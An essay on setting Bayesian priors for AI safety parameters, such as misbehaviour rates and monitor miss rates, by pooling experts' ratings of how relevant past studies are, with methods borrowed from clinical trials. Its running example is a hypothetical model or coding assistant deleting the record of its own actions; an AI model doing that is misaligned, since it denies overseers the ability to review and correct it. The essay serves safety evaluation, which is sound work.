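# Setting priors for AI safety parameters from expert ratings of how relevant past studies are

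## Why a prior matters when direct data are few

Whether an AI system is safe enough to use often depends on a few numbers that nobody can measure well in advance, called AI safety parameters. One example is a misbehaviour rate, the share of runs in which a model does a specified bad thing, such as deleting the record of its own actions. Another is the miss rate of a monitor, a second system that reads the model's output and raises an alarm. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that pass without an alarm. A third is novice gain, which is how much more often untrained people complete a dangerous task with the model than without it.

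Direct data on these numbers are scarce. A new model has no track record, the behaviour in question may be rare, and tests cost money. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars in computation. They built *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, with evaluations of fewer than 20 data points in mind. Earlier studies of other models are often easier to find. One way to use them is to ask experts how relevant each study is to the new system and turn their ratings into a prior, the probability distribution that an analyst gives to a parameter before seeing the new data.

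### Fifty clean runs

Suppose a model never misbehaves in 50 test runs. The raw estimate of its misbehaviour rate is 0%, which is hard to believe. A model with a true rate of 5% would also complete 50 runs without misbehaving about 8% of the time (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077).

Bayesian statistics handles this by combining a prior and a likelihood. The prior describes how plausible each possible rate p was before the data were observed. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible p, here (1 − p)^50. Multiplying the two at every value of p, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior, the distribution that describes how plausible each p is given the data.

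For a rate p, the arithmetic is easiest with a Beta prior. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b). The likelihood of k failures in n runs has the same form, so observing them updates a Beta(a, b) prior to a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior.

The flat prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After 0 failures in 50 runs, the posterior is Beta(1, 51), with a mean of 1/52, or about 1.9%. Under Beta(1, b), the probability that the rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^b, so the 95% upper bound solves (1 − x)^51 = 0.05, which gives about 5.7%.

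An analyst might instead choose Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1%, because similar models misbehaved about once in a hundred runs. The same data update this prior to Beta(1, 149), which has a mean of 1/150, about 0.7%, and a 95% upper bound of about 2.0%. If the rule for release were "below 3% with 95% probability", the model would pass under this second prior and fail under the first.

The analyst with the flat prior would need 148 clean runs to reach the 2.0% bound, so the second prior is equivalent to 98 clean runs that nobody carried out. This greatly reduces the testing needed if the earlier models were a good guide. If they were not, and the true rate is 5%, the second prior's bound is too low, while the flat prior's bound still covers the true rate. The choice of prior makes little difference when there is plenty of data. After 5,000 clean runs, the bounds are 0.060% with the flat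 prior and 0.059% with the second.

Simulations show the same pattern. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) simulated a system with a known reliability of 58.6% and compared flat priors with priors centred on the truth. With between 100 and 1,000 samples in each of four task groups, the error was 0.78 percentage points with flat priors and 0.64 with centred ones. With ten times as many samples, the errors were 0.68 and 0.66 respectively. The gain was modest even in the smaller case, but that case had 1,900 samples in total, far more than many safety tests. They attribute the gain to the priors being well placed and warn that a misplaced prior would not deliver it.

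Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, tested priors taken from an earlier system that is related to the new one but not identical. They made eight synthetic models, each a set of 30 biased coins standing for 30 test questions, then randomly "updated" each one. The updates changed the ranking of the eight models in about 86% of cases, though the old and new rankings stayed strongly correlated. They used trials of the old versions as the prior for ranking the new ones. This gave more accurate rankings than a flat prior when the new versions had only a few trials of their own. With the heaviest priors, which used up to 16 old trials per question, the rankings became less accurate than with a flat prior as new trials came in, because the old results kept outweighing the new. This was a fairly easy test, since each update only slightly changed the distribution that the coins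 came from. A real successor model, with different training, could differ from its predecessor by much more.

### The logit scale and sampling error

The Beta family is convenient for one rate at a time. Statisticians usually combine results from many studies on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −2.2, 1% becomes −4.6 and 0.1% becomes −6.9. The scale has no floor or ceiling, so an analyst can put an ordinary bell curve on it without giving any probability to negative rates. A fall from 10% to 1% is about as large on this scale as a fall from 1% to 0.1%, which suits rare events. The novice's gain is a difference between two rates and can be negative, so the analyst converts both groups' success rates to logits and takes the difference.

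Past estimates also have sampling error, the difference between an estimate and the true value that arises because the number of observations is finite. For example, 3 failures in 100 runs give an estimated failure rate of 3%, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points (the square root of 0.03 × 0.97/100). Increasing the number of runs to 100,000 would make the estimate much more precise, but it would not reduce the difference between the model studied and the target system (the system that needs the prior), which is what relevance ratings address.

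### Asking for a value, or asking for relevance

Experts can contribute to a prior in two ways. The more familiar is to estimate the parameter itself. *Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial* used this approach for a trial in which pharmacists worked to reduce medication errors in primary care. A panel that had not seen the results estimated the outcomes in each arm, and their estimates became the prior. *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution* (Lan, Plint and colleagues, 2022) also drew a prior from experts, for a trial of treatments for bronchiolitis in infants. Anything the experts hear beforehand can influence their estimates. The PINCER investigators told their panel what size of effect the trial could detect and acknowledged that this may have served as an anchor, though they saw no cause for concern in the answers.

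The other way is to take the numbers from past studies and ask experts only how relevant each study is to the case at hand. An expert who has no idea whether a new model misbehaves in 0.1% or 3% of runs may still be able to judge whether a test of last year's model, with different tools and a different definition of misbehaviour, is a useful guide. This method still relies on judgement, but on a question that experts may be better placed to answer, and other people can inspect each rating alongside the study it concerns. However, the prior can only be as good as the existing studies. If all of them overstate the rate, the relevance ratings will not reveal it.

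### The chain, and where it came from

The procedure has five steps. First, an analyst collects estimates of the parameter from earlier studies, along with their sampling errors. Second, several experts rate how informative each study is about the target system, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Third, the analyst pools these ratings into one relevance weight per study. Fourth, the analyst fits a hierarchical model to the estimates, using the weights. The model treats the true values in the different studies as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's centre and spread. Fifth, the analyst uses the fitted model to compute a predictive distribution for the true value in a new, unstudied case. This distribution is the prior for the target system, and direct data then update it just as the 50 clean runs updated the two Beta priors.

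The method comes from clinical trials. Some trials assign whole hospitals or clinics to a treatment, instead of individual patients. To plan one, researchers need to know the intracluster correlation coefficient, which measures how much more alike patients in the same hospital are than patients in different hospitals. Like an AI safety parameter, the coefficient affects a decision, has not yet been measured in the planned study, and has many published estimates from settings that resemble the planned one to varying degrees. *Prior distributions for the intracluster correlation coefficient, based on multiple previous estimates* (Turner et al., 2005) builds priors from such estimates and gives less influence to those from less relevant outcomes or populations. Turner and colleagues found that this downweighting can make the resulting prior more precise.

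Turner and colleagues set the weights themselves. Tishkovskaya, Sutton and colleagues (2023) later used a panel. In *Determining the sample size for a cluster-randomised trial using knowledge elicitation*, they had eight members of a stroke trial's team rate 16 earlier trials, because the existing guidance on choosing weights was hard to follow and one analyst's choices were bound to be subjective.

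### Priors in AI evaluation today

AI evaluation has adopted some of these methods, though not widely. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes hierarchical models as largely absent from evaluation practice, despite their long use in other sciences. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a toolkit for small evaluations, considers a fully Bayesian version but stays with frequentist methods, which use no priors. The US standards agency NIST compared simpler methods with a type of hierarchical model in its publication AI 800-3. The hierarchical models gave similar accuracy estimates and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently, but required more assumptions. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, use a hierarchical model to get more out of limited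 data on how well models resist attack. All of this work pools information across the prompts, tasks or models of an evaluation, but not with published studies of other systems.

The priors are mostly flat or weak. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a flat prior, which treats every score as equally likely, is often unreasonable because evaluators usually know something about how models from the same family or developer perform. Their worked examples still start from a generic bell curve on the logit scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which they call mildly informative. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a tool from the same institute, ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. Its prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 on the same scale, which puts about 95% of the probability on rates between 5% and 95%.

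These priors are sensible defaults for ordinary benchmark scores, but they are far from weak for rare misbehaviour. The table shows each prior applied to a single rate, without the further layers of both models, and updated on the same 0 failures in 50 runs.

| Prior | Prior probability that the rate is below 1% | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), flat | 1% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
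| Normal(0, 1.5) on the logit scale | 0.1% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Normal(0, 1) on the logit scale | 0.0002% | 5.8% | 11% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 63% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The standard logit prior gives a rate below 1% a probability of two in a million. After 50 runs in which the event never occurs, the estimated rate is still three times as high as it would be under the flat prior. For a misbehaviour rate, this at least errs towards caution. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call the HiBayES priors non-informative, while Luettgau and colleagues describe them differently, and neither description seems right for rare events.

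Pilditch handles low rates in another way. When estimated performance falls below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of its uncertainty interval by five before deciding whether to stop, so that rare successes have more chance to appear. Users can also move the centre of the prior. For example, someone re-testing a model that earlier scored 75% can set the centre to logit(0.75), about 1.1. Pilditch estimates that 10 to 20 test items are enough to override a badly chosen centre when performance is moderate, but the table suggests that rare behaviour requires considerably more. Moving the centre is the simplest way to use a past study, because it relies on a single earlier result on the same benchmark. The user has to judge whether that result is relevant without any formal help.

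Other papers use earlier results or expert opinion in different ways. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran six older models ten times on each question and used their success rates to estimate where a new model ranks among them. The older models' results provide information about the questions, but the prior over the new model's ability stays flat. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues replace the single prior with a set of priors, which can express an expert's vague or partial beliefs, and report the range of conclusions the set allows. They leave better ways of eliciting those beliefs to future work. Hariri and colleagues use a flat prior for their main results and list priors from past runs and from experts among the directions for future work.

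None of these papers applies the full method to an AI parameter. Some use the hierarchical model, some reuse earlier results, and one can incorporate expert belief, but none asks experts to rate how relevant past studies are and pools their answers into weights. Such an application may exist elsewhere in the literature, but for now the worked examples come from clinical trials.

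## What relevance means and how experts rate it

A past study is relevant to a target system to the extent that the true value the study tried to measure is likely to be close to the true value for that system. Experts ignore the study's mistakes and noise when they rate its relevance. For example, suppose evaluators ran last year's model 100 times and counted how often it deleted the record of its own actions. To rate how relevant that study is to a new model, an expert imagines the same test with no errors and unlimited runs, then judges how far its result could be from the new model's rate in the planned use.

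The definition of relevance comes from medical statistics. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) advise analysts to first write down the target question: the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Analysts then write a short protocol for an idealised version of each past study, based on what its investigators planned to do. Differences between the actual study and its idealised version are internal biases, which lower the study's quality. Differences between the idealised version and the target question are external biases, which lower the study's relevance. Relevance therefore depends on the question as well as the study. For example, a test of last year's model might be a good guide to the new model's misbehaviour rate but useless for estimating novice gain.

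### What relevance leaves out

Relevance is separate from precision. The statistical model already accounts for sampling error, so an expert who rates a study low because it is small penalises it twice. The stroke panel of Tishkovskaya and colleagues gave its highest ratings to a small feasibility trial whose own estimate was too imprecise to use for planning.

Quality is harder to separate from relevance. Rietbergen (2016), in *Quantitative Evidence Synthesis with Power Priors*, gives the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that European regulators recommended suspending in 2010 because it might harm the heart. Most of the randomised trials had tested whether the drug controlled diabetes, so they were rigorous but provided little evidence about heart disease. Observational studies had examined heart disease directly but had a higher risk of bias. Villner and Bottai (2025), in *A Review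 of Methods for Research Synthesis*, describe this as a general pattern: randomised trials tend to have low internal and high external bias, and observational studies often have the reverse. An AI evaluator could face the same choice between a carefully controlled test in an artificial environment and a rough count from real users' logs.

An expert may also give a study a low rating because its result looks wrong. Suppose an expert believes that a new model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs and gives low ratings to every study that found a rate above 1%. The prior will then be close to the expert's own guess while appearing to rest on published evidence. Some power priors do something similar automatically. A power prior counts each past observation as a fraction of a new one, and these set that fraction by how closely the old and new results agree. Rietbergen prefers weights fixed in advance,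 because they can reflect similarity of design instead of similarity of results.

Finally, some experts are better judges than others. Analysts account for this by giving each expert an importance weight when they pool the ratings.

### The exact meaning of a weight

According to the guidance that Tishkovskaya and colleagues cite, a relevance weight should express the share of a study's non-sampling variance that is not due to bias. Non-sampling variance describes how much the true values would differ even if every study had unlimited data. Part of it is ordinary variation among cases that look equally suitable. The rest comes from mismatches with the target question. If τ² is the ordinary between-study variance and d² is the variance that the mismatches add, the weight is

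w = τ² / (τ² + d²)

A study with no mismatch has a weight of 1. If the mismatches add as much variance as there was already, the weight is 0.5, and if they add four times as much, it is 0.2.

For example, if the typical misbehaviour rate is 1% and τ is 0.5 on the logit scale, the true rate for a study with a weight of 1 would lie between about 0.4% and 2.6% with 95% probability. With a weight of 0.5 the range is 0.25% to 3.9%, and with a weight of 0.2 it is 0.1% to 8.3%.

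Spiegelhalter and Best (2003), in *Bayesian approaches to multiple sources of evidence and uncertainty*, had earlier used a ratio of the same form to measure quality:

q = σE² / (σE² + σI²)

Here σE² is the variance due to external bias and σI² is the variance due to internal bias. They assumed that σE² was the same for every study, so it has the same role as τ² above, and only internal flaws lower a study's q. A trial with no internal flaws would therefore have a weight of 1 even if it studied the wrong population.

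Spiegelhalter and Best applied the formula to three sources comparing two hip implants, the Stanmore and the Charnley. They gave the randomised trial a weight of 1, a Swedish registry 0.5, and a case series from a single hospital 0.2, based on judgement about the type of study. With equal weights, the estimated rate of repeat operations with the Stanmore was 0.54 times the rate with the Charnley, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.78. With the chosen weights, the ratio was 0.61 (0.36 to 0.98). When they lowered the registry to 0.1 and the case series to 0.05, the ratio became 0.82 (0.36 to 1.67), so it was no longer clear which implant had the lower rate. Because the conclusion depended on weights that nobody had measured, they recommend repeating the analysis with different ones.

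Few experts could rate relevance in these terms. They would need to know how much comparable studies vary (τ), because the weight depends on τ as well as on the mismatch (d). If d is 1 on the logit scale, the weight is 0.2 when τ is 0.5 and 0.5 when τ is 1. Even Spiegelhalter and Best could not estimate the between-study variation accurately from three sources and had to rely heavily on judgement.

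Variances are also difficult to judge directly. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (Morgan, Wason and colleagues, 2025) reports a general consensus that experts should be asked only about observable quantities, and cites evidence that people are poor at specifying standard deviations. An expert who rates a study 0.5 probably means something like "about half as useful", which may not correspond to doubling the variance.

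### Ways of asking

The simplest format is a single score from 0 to 1, or a percentage. It is quick, but experts can interpret the same number in different ways. Rietbergen told a panel that 50% meant being willing to include half of the information in a study. The organisers need to choose between this power-prior reading and the share-of-variance reading before they write the instructions.

Ranking past studies by relevance requires less from experts than rating each one. In an earlier exercise, Rietbergen asked one expert a single open question about the order of relevance of four trials of heart monitoring during labour. The analysts then tried six sets of weights that kept this order and used between 38% and 77% of the old data. The average estimate of the risk ratio stayed between 0.71 and 0.75, and the conclusions did not change. Rietbergen warns that results from other data may be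 more sensitive to the exact weights. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top study closely matches the target or is only the best of a poor set.

*Prior distributions for the intracluster correlation coefficient, based on multiple previous estimates* used a few levels of relevance, each with its own weight. This makes rating easier but hides differences in relevance between studies at the same level.

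A points system lets anyone check the reasons for a score. *Systematically Defined Informative Priors in Bayesian Estimation* (Schulz, Zondervan-Zwijnenburg and colleagues, 2021) describes one built for a study of anxiety and depression in mothers and adolescents. Four of the authors, all experts in the field, agreed on ten criteria worth 5 to 20 points each. A past study earned 15 points for relying only on direct observation of the families and 10 for covering a similar age range. Its total out of 100 became its weight. But adding up points lets a study's strengths compensate for a mismatch that should rule it out. Rietbergen makes this objection to quality scales, on which a study too short to observe the outcome can still score well. The system also gave meta-analyses 10 points on the grounds that they provide more comprehensive evidence, so its scores mix precision with relevance.

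Tishkovskaya and colleagues instead asked each expert for one rating of the study's population and intervention and another for each outcome it measured. A trial could then contribute strongly through one outcome and weakly through another. Separate ratings also suit AI evaluations that test one model for several kinds of misbehaviour.

The last format comes closest to the formal definition, though it doesn't mention variance. Experts give a range for how far each mismatch could shift the result, wide enough that the true shift is twice as likely to lie inside it as outside. *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative* used this format for studies of a treatment given in pregnancy. Four assessors, mostly statisticians, judged internal bias, and four others who knew the treatment judged external bias. For a study of first pregnancies that was almost entirely relevant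 to all pregnancies, an assessor might mark a range of 0.9 to 1.11, meaning that the mismatch would probably change the effect by no more than about a tenth in either direction. *Dietary energy density and adiposity* used the same scales and noted that an assessor could give a study of adults almost no weight in a question about children by marking a very wide range.

Ranges convert directly into weights. Suppose an expert thinks the mismatch between an old model and a new one would probably change the odds of misbehaviour by no more than a factor of two in either direction. This implies a d of about 0.72 on the logit scale. If τ is 0.5, the weight is about 0.33. The expert doesn't need to know anything about τ, which the analyst can estimate or vary separately. Collecting the ranges takes time, because the expert must give one for every mismatch in every study.

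We cannot yet choose between these formats based on their accuracy. Tishkovskaya and colleagues could only partly assess the validity of their ratings because they had no gold standard to compare them with. For AI, ranges seem best when there are only a few studies, because their meaning is clear and an expert can be asked to defend them. With dozens of studies, split scores are more practical.

### Four experts and four studies

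Rietbergen tested whether experts could agree on study weights without meeting. The test, first published in the article *Expert Elicitation of Study Weights for Bayesian Analysis and Meta-Analysis* (2014), used the Delphi technique, in which each expert answers alone, then sees the others' anonymous answers and reasons and can revise.

The target was a 2009 trial of rosiglitazone and heart disease. The past evidence was two observational studies of heart disease and two randomised trials that measured only surrogate outcomes, which may or may not predict heart disease. Five experts agreed to take part and four finished: a general practitioner, a vascular specialist, a methodologist and an epidemiologist. They read the papers, ranked the four past studies and stated what percentage of each study's information they would include.

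After three rounds, all four experts gave the same ranking. This consensus was fairly easy to reach because everyone had ranked the observational studies above the trials from the start. The weights, which ranged from 5% to 90% in the first round, converged only partly, and the experts continued to disagree more about the two most relevant studies than about the other two. The stroke panel showed the same pattern. This is unfortunate because the studies with the highest weights influence the prior most.

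The experts' written reasons show why they disagreed. The methodologist gave every study a low weight, partly because the most relevant ones were observational. The general practitioner replied that observational studies were closer to real life. The methodologist was judging quality while the general practitioner was judging relevance, so more rounds might not have settled their disagreement. The general practitioner had also assumed at first that the weights must add up to 100.

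Some of the convergence was clearly useful. The epidemiologist changed her ranking after the vascular specialist pointed out that her main argument rested on a factual error. The vascular specialist, in turn, felt more confident in his ranking because two of the other three experts shared it. Their agreement gave him a reason to feel confident, but it is only weak evidence that the ranking was right.

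The results are therefore encouraging about agreement on ranks and less so about agreement on weights, but they do not measure validity. Rietbergen treats agreement as a sign of reliability that cannot establish that the weights are correct. The study also used only one small panel and did not check whether other experts, or the same experts a year later, would have given similar answers. The experts had the full papers and were told to ignore the results. Rietbergen thought that hiding the results would be better but often unfeasible. Each round had a two-week deadline, but some replies took several months.

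### Training, and whether to show past results

Misunderstandings like the one about weights adding up to 100 are a reason to train experts first. Morgan and colleagues reviewed 41 papers, published between 1996 and 2024, on eliciting expert judgements for clinical trials, including judgements about treatment effects and about how far a trial should borrow from other data. Only 22 of the papers reported training or preparing the experts. These were 12 of the 14 papers on rare diseases and 10 of the 27 on other conditions. Some studies may have trained their experts without reporting it.

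Some organisers trained experts by teaching probability or running a practice exercise, while others sent an evidence dossier of publications and background on the condition and treatment. Organisers cannot tell whether experts have read a dossier, so some went through it again at the meeting. Morgan and colleagues prefer live interviews or meetings to questionnaires that experts complete alone, because unsupervised experts quite often answer on the wrong scale. They found little that was specific to judging the relevance of past studies, and singled out Rietbergen's ranking exercise as novel.

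The papers disagree about whether the dossier should include past results. Pokharel and colleagues, who asked rheumatologists about treatments for arthritis, worried that experts would treat the exercise as a test and try to match the published evidence. They warned their experts about this and told them that their own opinions might reasonably differ. Morgan and colleagues contrast this with the view of Brown and colleagues, who studied a treatment for blocked urinary tracts before birth and valued examples and training exercises as a way to reduce bias. These positions don't directly conflict, because an organiser can provide a practice exercise without revealing real results. Morgan and colleagues conclude that training is essential despite Pokharel and colleagues' concern, because otherwise experts will rely on whichever studies they happen to know.

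An expert who rates the relevance of past studies has no good reason to look at their results, because the results enter the calculation separately. If they also influence the ratings, the analysis counts them twice. This differs from estimating a treatment effect, where an expert has good reason to look at past results because they are evidence about the effect.

### A hard case: the same family or the same task

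Suppose a developer wants a prior for how often its new coding assistant deletes the record of its own actions. Two past studies are available, both well run and the same size. Study A tested the developer's previous model on customer-service tasks, where the model could delete its record of a conversation. Study B tested a rival company's model on the same coding tasks as the target.

Under this definition, an expert rates Study A by estimating how much the rate would change if the developer moved its model from customer service to coding. For Study B, the expert estimates how much the rate would change if the developer's own model replaced the rival's. Both estimates depend on whether this misbehaviour comes mainly from a model's training or from its situation.

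Imagine two experts who disagree about this. The first thinks that training matters most, and that a change of task would alter the odds by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, while a change of developer would alter them by a factor of four. The second believes the reverse. With τ at 0.5, and treating the previous model's training as a close match, these ranges give the following weights:

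| | Study A: same family, different task | Study B: rival's model, same task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who thinks training matters most | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Expert who thinks the task matters most | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Simple average | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Averaging the experts' scores makes the studies look equally and moderately relevant, which neither expert believes. If the organisers had asked only for a single score, they would see that the experts disagree but not why. Asking for a separate range for each mismatch shows that the experts differ on one factual question, which data on how misbehaviour varies across models and tasks could help answer.

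The case also shows a weakness in the medical categories. Turner and colleagues treat the kinds of external bias as independent, so that an analyst can add up their variances. In AI, a mismatch in the model and a mismatch in the task may interact. For example, a model might delete records only when it has access to the file system and has been trained to finish tasks regardless of the consequences. Considering either difference alone would then reveal little. When experts think an interaction is likely, they should be able to give one range for the combination of mismatches.

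### What an AI dossier should contain

The four parts of a medical target question carry over to AI reasonably well. The model takes the place of the population, its tools and safeguards take the place of the intervention, and the behaviour counted is the outcome. A comparison group is needed only for parameters such as novice gain. The dossier should describe the target system and every past study under the same headings:

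| Attribute | What to record | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training method | Developer, model family, size, and the main stages of training | The old model had no reinforcement learning on long tasks |
| Task | Instructions, length and subject of the runs | Short questions in the study, day-long projects in the target |
| Tools and access | What the model could read, change or run | The old model could not delete files |
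| Safeguards | Filters, monitors and human approval | The study turned off a filter that the target system will use |
| Behaviour and grader | The definition of a failure, and who or what applied it | The study counted attempts, while the target counts only successes |
| Elicitation effort | How hard the testers tried to produce the behaviour | Expert attackers in the study, ordinary users in the target |
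| Comparison group | What people without the model could use | Internet access in the study, none in the target |

Some entries can concern either relevance or quality. A study is less relevant if its grader correctly applied a broader definition of misbehaviour than the target's, but it is flawed if the grader missed half the cases it was supposed to count. Similarly, if the target concerns determined attackers, a study of ordinary use is less relevant because its elicitation effort differs, while a study that tried to simulate determined attackers but gave them only ten minutes is flawed. A separate group can assess such flaws, as in the pregnancy studies, and the number of runs can go straight to the analyst.

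The idealised protocols also make it easier to hide results from the experts. Turner and colleagues point out that an assessor can judge external bias without seeing the original publication if the protocol is adequate. The organisers can therefore prepare a page on each study's design that omits the results, and ask for ratings and reasons before revealing anything else. *Elicitation of expert prior opinion*, on a trial for a rare childhood disease, is a partial precedent. Its fifteen experts gave opinions on two treatments, and the investigators combined those opinions with previously unseen data from a trial in a related disease.

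Hiding the results will not always work in AI, because many experts will recognise a well-known evaluation from its design and remember its results. The organisers can at least ask which studies each expert recognised and check whether experts who recognised a study rated it differently from those who did not. Once the ratings are recorded, the organisers can reveal the results and let experts change their ratings, provided they keep both versions and ask for a reason. Learning that a tool was broken during the tests is a good reason to reconsider a study, though it belongs in the assessment of quality rather than relevance. A surprisingly high misbehaviour rate does not justify a change, because a prior should be able to include results that the experts did not expect.

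## How several experts' ratings become one weight

After the rating exercise, the analyst has a rating from every expert for every study, but the hierarchical model needs one number per study. The simplest solution is a weighted average. If expert i gives study j the rating r_ij, the study's relevance weight is

w_j = v_1 r_1j + v_2 r_2j + … + v_n r_nj

where v_1 to v_n are the experts' importance weights, which are never negative and add up to 1.

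### Pooling ratings or pooling priors

The analyst could instead turn each expert's ratings into a separate prior and then pool the priors, which can give a very different answer from combining the ratings first.

For the coding assistant from the previous section, suppose Study A, of the developer's previous model, found a misbehaviour rate of 1%, and Study B, of a rival's model, found 20%. The expert who thinks training matters most rated the studies 0.59 and 0.11, and the expert who thinks the task matters most rated them 0.11 and 0.59. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every prior is a bell curve on the logit scale with a standard deviation of 0.8, centred on the average of the two results weighted by the ratings.

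| Prior | Centre | Probability that the rate is below 1% | Probability that the rate is above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who thinks training matters most | 1.6% | 26% | 0.04% |
| Expert who thinks the task matters most | 13% | 0.04% | 26% |
| One prior from the averaged ratings | 4.8% | 2% | 2% |
| Average of the two experts' priors | Two peaks | 13% | 13% |

Averaging the experts' ratings gives a rate above 20% about one-sixth the probability that averaging their priors does, because it treats both studies as only moderately relevant.

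The order of the steps also affects how much influence each expert has. Suppose one expert rates Study A at 0.9 and Study B at 0.1, while a harsher expert rates both at 0.1. If the analyst averages the ratings first, they come to 0.5 and 0.1, so Study A has 83% of the influence on the prior's centre. If the analyst first builds a separate prior from each expert's ratings, Study A has 90% of the influence in one and 50% in the other, which average to 70%. Averaging the ratings first therefore gives less weight to the harsher expert's view that the studies are equally relevant.

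There is still a good argument for pooling the ratings. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, Dietrich and List (2014) distinguish basic events from derivative ones, and suggest pooling the probabilities of the basic events first and using the results to constrain the probabilities of the derivative ones. Their theory is about probabilities, which relevance ratings are not, but similar reasoning applies. The experts judged the relevance of each study and never stated a prior, so the ratings are the basic judgements. Pooling them also gives each study one weight that anyone can inspect. A sensible compromise is to use the pooled ratings for the main analysis and compute each expert's own prior as a check.

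The type of average matters too. Under the formal definition of a relevance weight, w = τ²/(τ² + d²), the two experts' views of Study A imply mismatch variances d² of about 0.18 and 2.05. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the variance to use is the average, about 1.12. With τ at 0.5, this gives a weight of 0.18, about half the simple average of the two ratings, 0.35. Averaging the variances gives the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is closer to the lowest rating than the ordinary average is. Analysts who collect ranges should therefore average the variances first and then convert the result to a weight. For scores from 0 to 1 given without a formal definition, an ordinary average is easier to defend, because the scores do not correspond to exact variances.

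### Linear and logarithmic pools

Statisticians mostly use two formulas to pool distributions. If expert i's prior has the density f_i(θ), the linear pool is the weighted average

f(θ) = v_1 f_1(θ) + … + v_n f_n(θ)

and the logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean

f(θ) = c × f_1(θ)^v_1 × … × f_n(θ)^v_n

where the constant c makes the total probability 1.

Suppose an optimist's prior for a misbehaviour rate is centred on 1% and a pessimist's on 20%. Both are Normal on the logit scale, with means of −4.60 and −1.39 and standard deviations of 0.5, and the experts have equal importance weights (v_i). The linear pool adds half of each curve together. Its mean is −2.99, and its variance is the average variance within the two priors (0.25) plus the variance between their means (2.57), which gives a standard deviation of 1.68. The logarithmic pool of two Normal curves is another Normal curve.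 Its precision (one divided by its variance) is the weighted average of the experts' precisions, and its mean is the average of their means weighted by v_i times precision. The mean is again −2.99, but the standard deviation is still 0.5.

| Prior | 95% range for the rate | Probability of a rate between 3% and 8% | Probability of a rate above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.4% to 2.6% | 1.3% | Almost 0 |
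| Pessimist | 8.6% to 40% | 1.7% | 76% |
| Linear pool | 0.4% to 36% | 1.5% | 38% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.9% to 12% | 70% | 0.6% |

The linear pool keeps both experts' peaks, while the logarithmic pool has a single peak near 5% and puts 70% of the probability in a range that both experts considered very unlikely. The logarithmic pool's 95% range excludes both experts' central estimates, and it would be just as narrow if those estimates were twice as far apart.

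Confident experts also have more influence in a logarithmic pool. If the optimist's standard deviation were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the centre of the pool would fall from 4.8% to 1.9%, even with equal importance weights. The linear pool would still give each expert half of the probability. For a safety parameter, the linear pool is therefore the better default when experts disagree strongly. When their priors mostly overlap, the two pools give similar answers.

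Both formulas assume that the experts are interpreting much the same evidence. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue for multiplying experts' probabilities instead of averaging them when the experts have separate private evidence. If two experts start from even odds, and independent evidence leads each to a probability of 90%, the combined evidence supports about 99% (0.81/0.82). Experts who have read the same dossier mostly share their evidence, so multiplying would count the dossier several times. Multiplying might suit two developers who have each run secret tests, but sharing the results would be better.

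### Why no pool has every attractive property

One attractive property is marginalisation, which means that merging possible outcomes gives the same answer before and after pooling. Linear pools have this property. To see how logarithmic pools can fail, suppose two experts divide their probability among three ranges:

| | Below 1% | 1% to 10% | Above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
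| Expert 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Linear pool | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Logarithmic pool | 42% | 42% | 15% |

Both experts think there is a 10% chance that the rate is above 10%, but the logarithmic pool gives 15%. If the analyst merges the two lower ranges before pooling, the logarithmic pool gives 10%. Dietrich and List report a theorem that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pools are the only pools that preserve unanimous opinions and make the pooled probability of each event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

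Another property is external Bayesianity, which means that updating each expert's prior on new data and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating. Logarithmic pools have this property. Updating multiplies each f_i by the same likelihood L, so the pool gains a factor of L^v_1 × … × L^v_n, which equals L because the importance weights add up to 1.

With a linear pool, the result depends on whether the experts' priors are averaged before or after updating, as the 50 clean runs from the first section show. Suppose one expert's prior is Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%, and the other's is Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 20%. Updating each prior and then averaging gives an estimated rate of 2.0%. Averaging first and then updating gives 0.75%, because the clean runs raise the first expert's weight from 50% to 97%, as that expert's prior made them more likely. The logarithmic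 pool gives 1.4% in either order.

Dietrich and List want external Bayesianity mainly because, without it, someone could influence the result by choosing when to release information. The linear pool lacks this property, but this also has an advantage, because an expert who predicted the data better gains influence. An analyst can keep this advantage and prevent manipulation by committing in advance to pool before updating.

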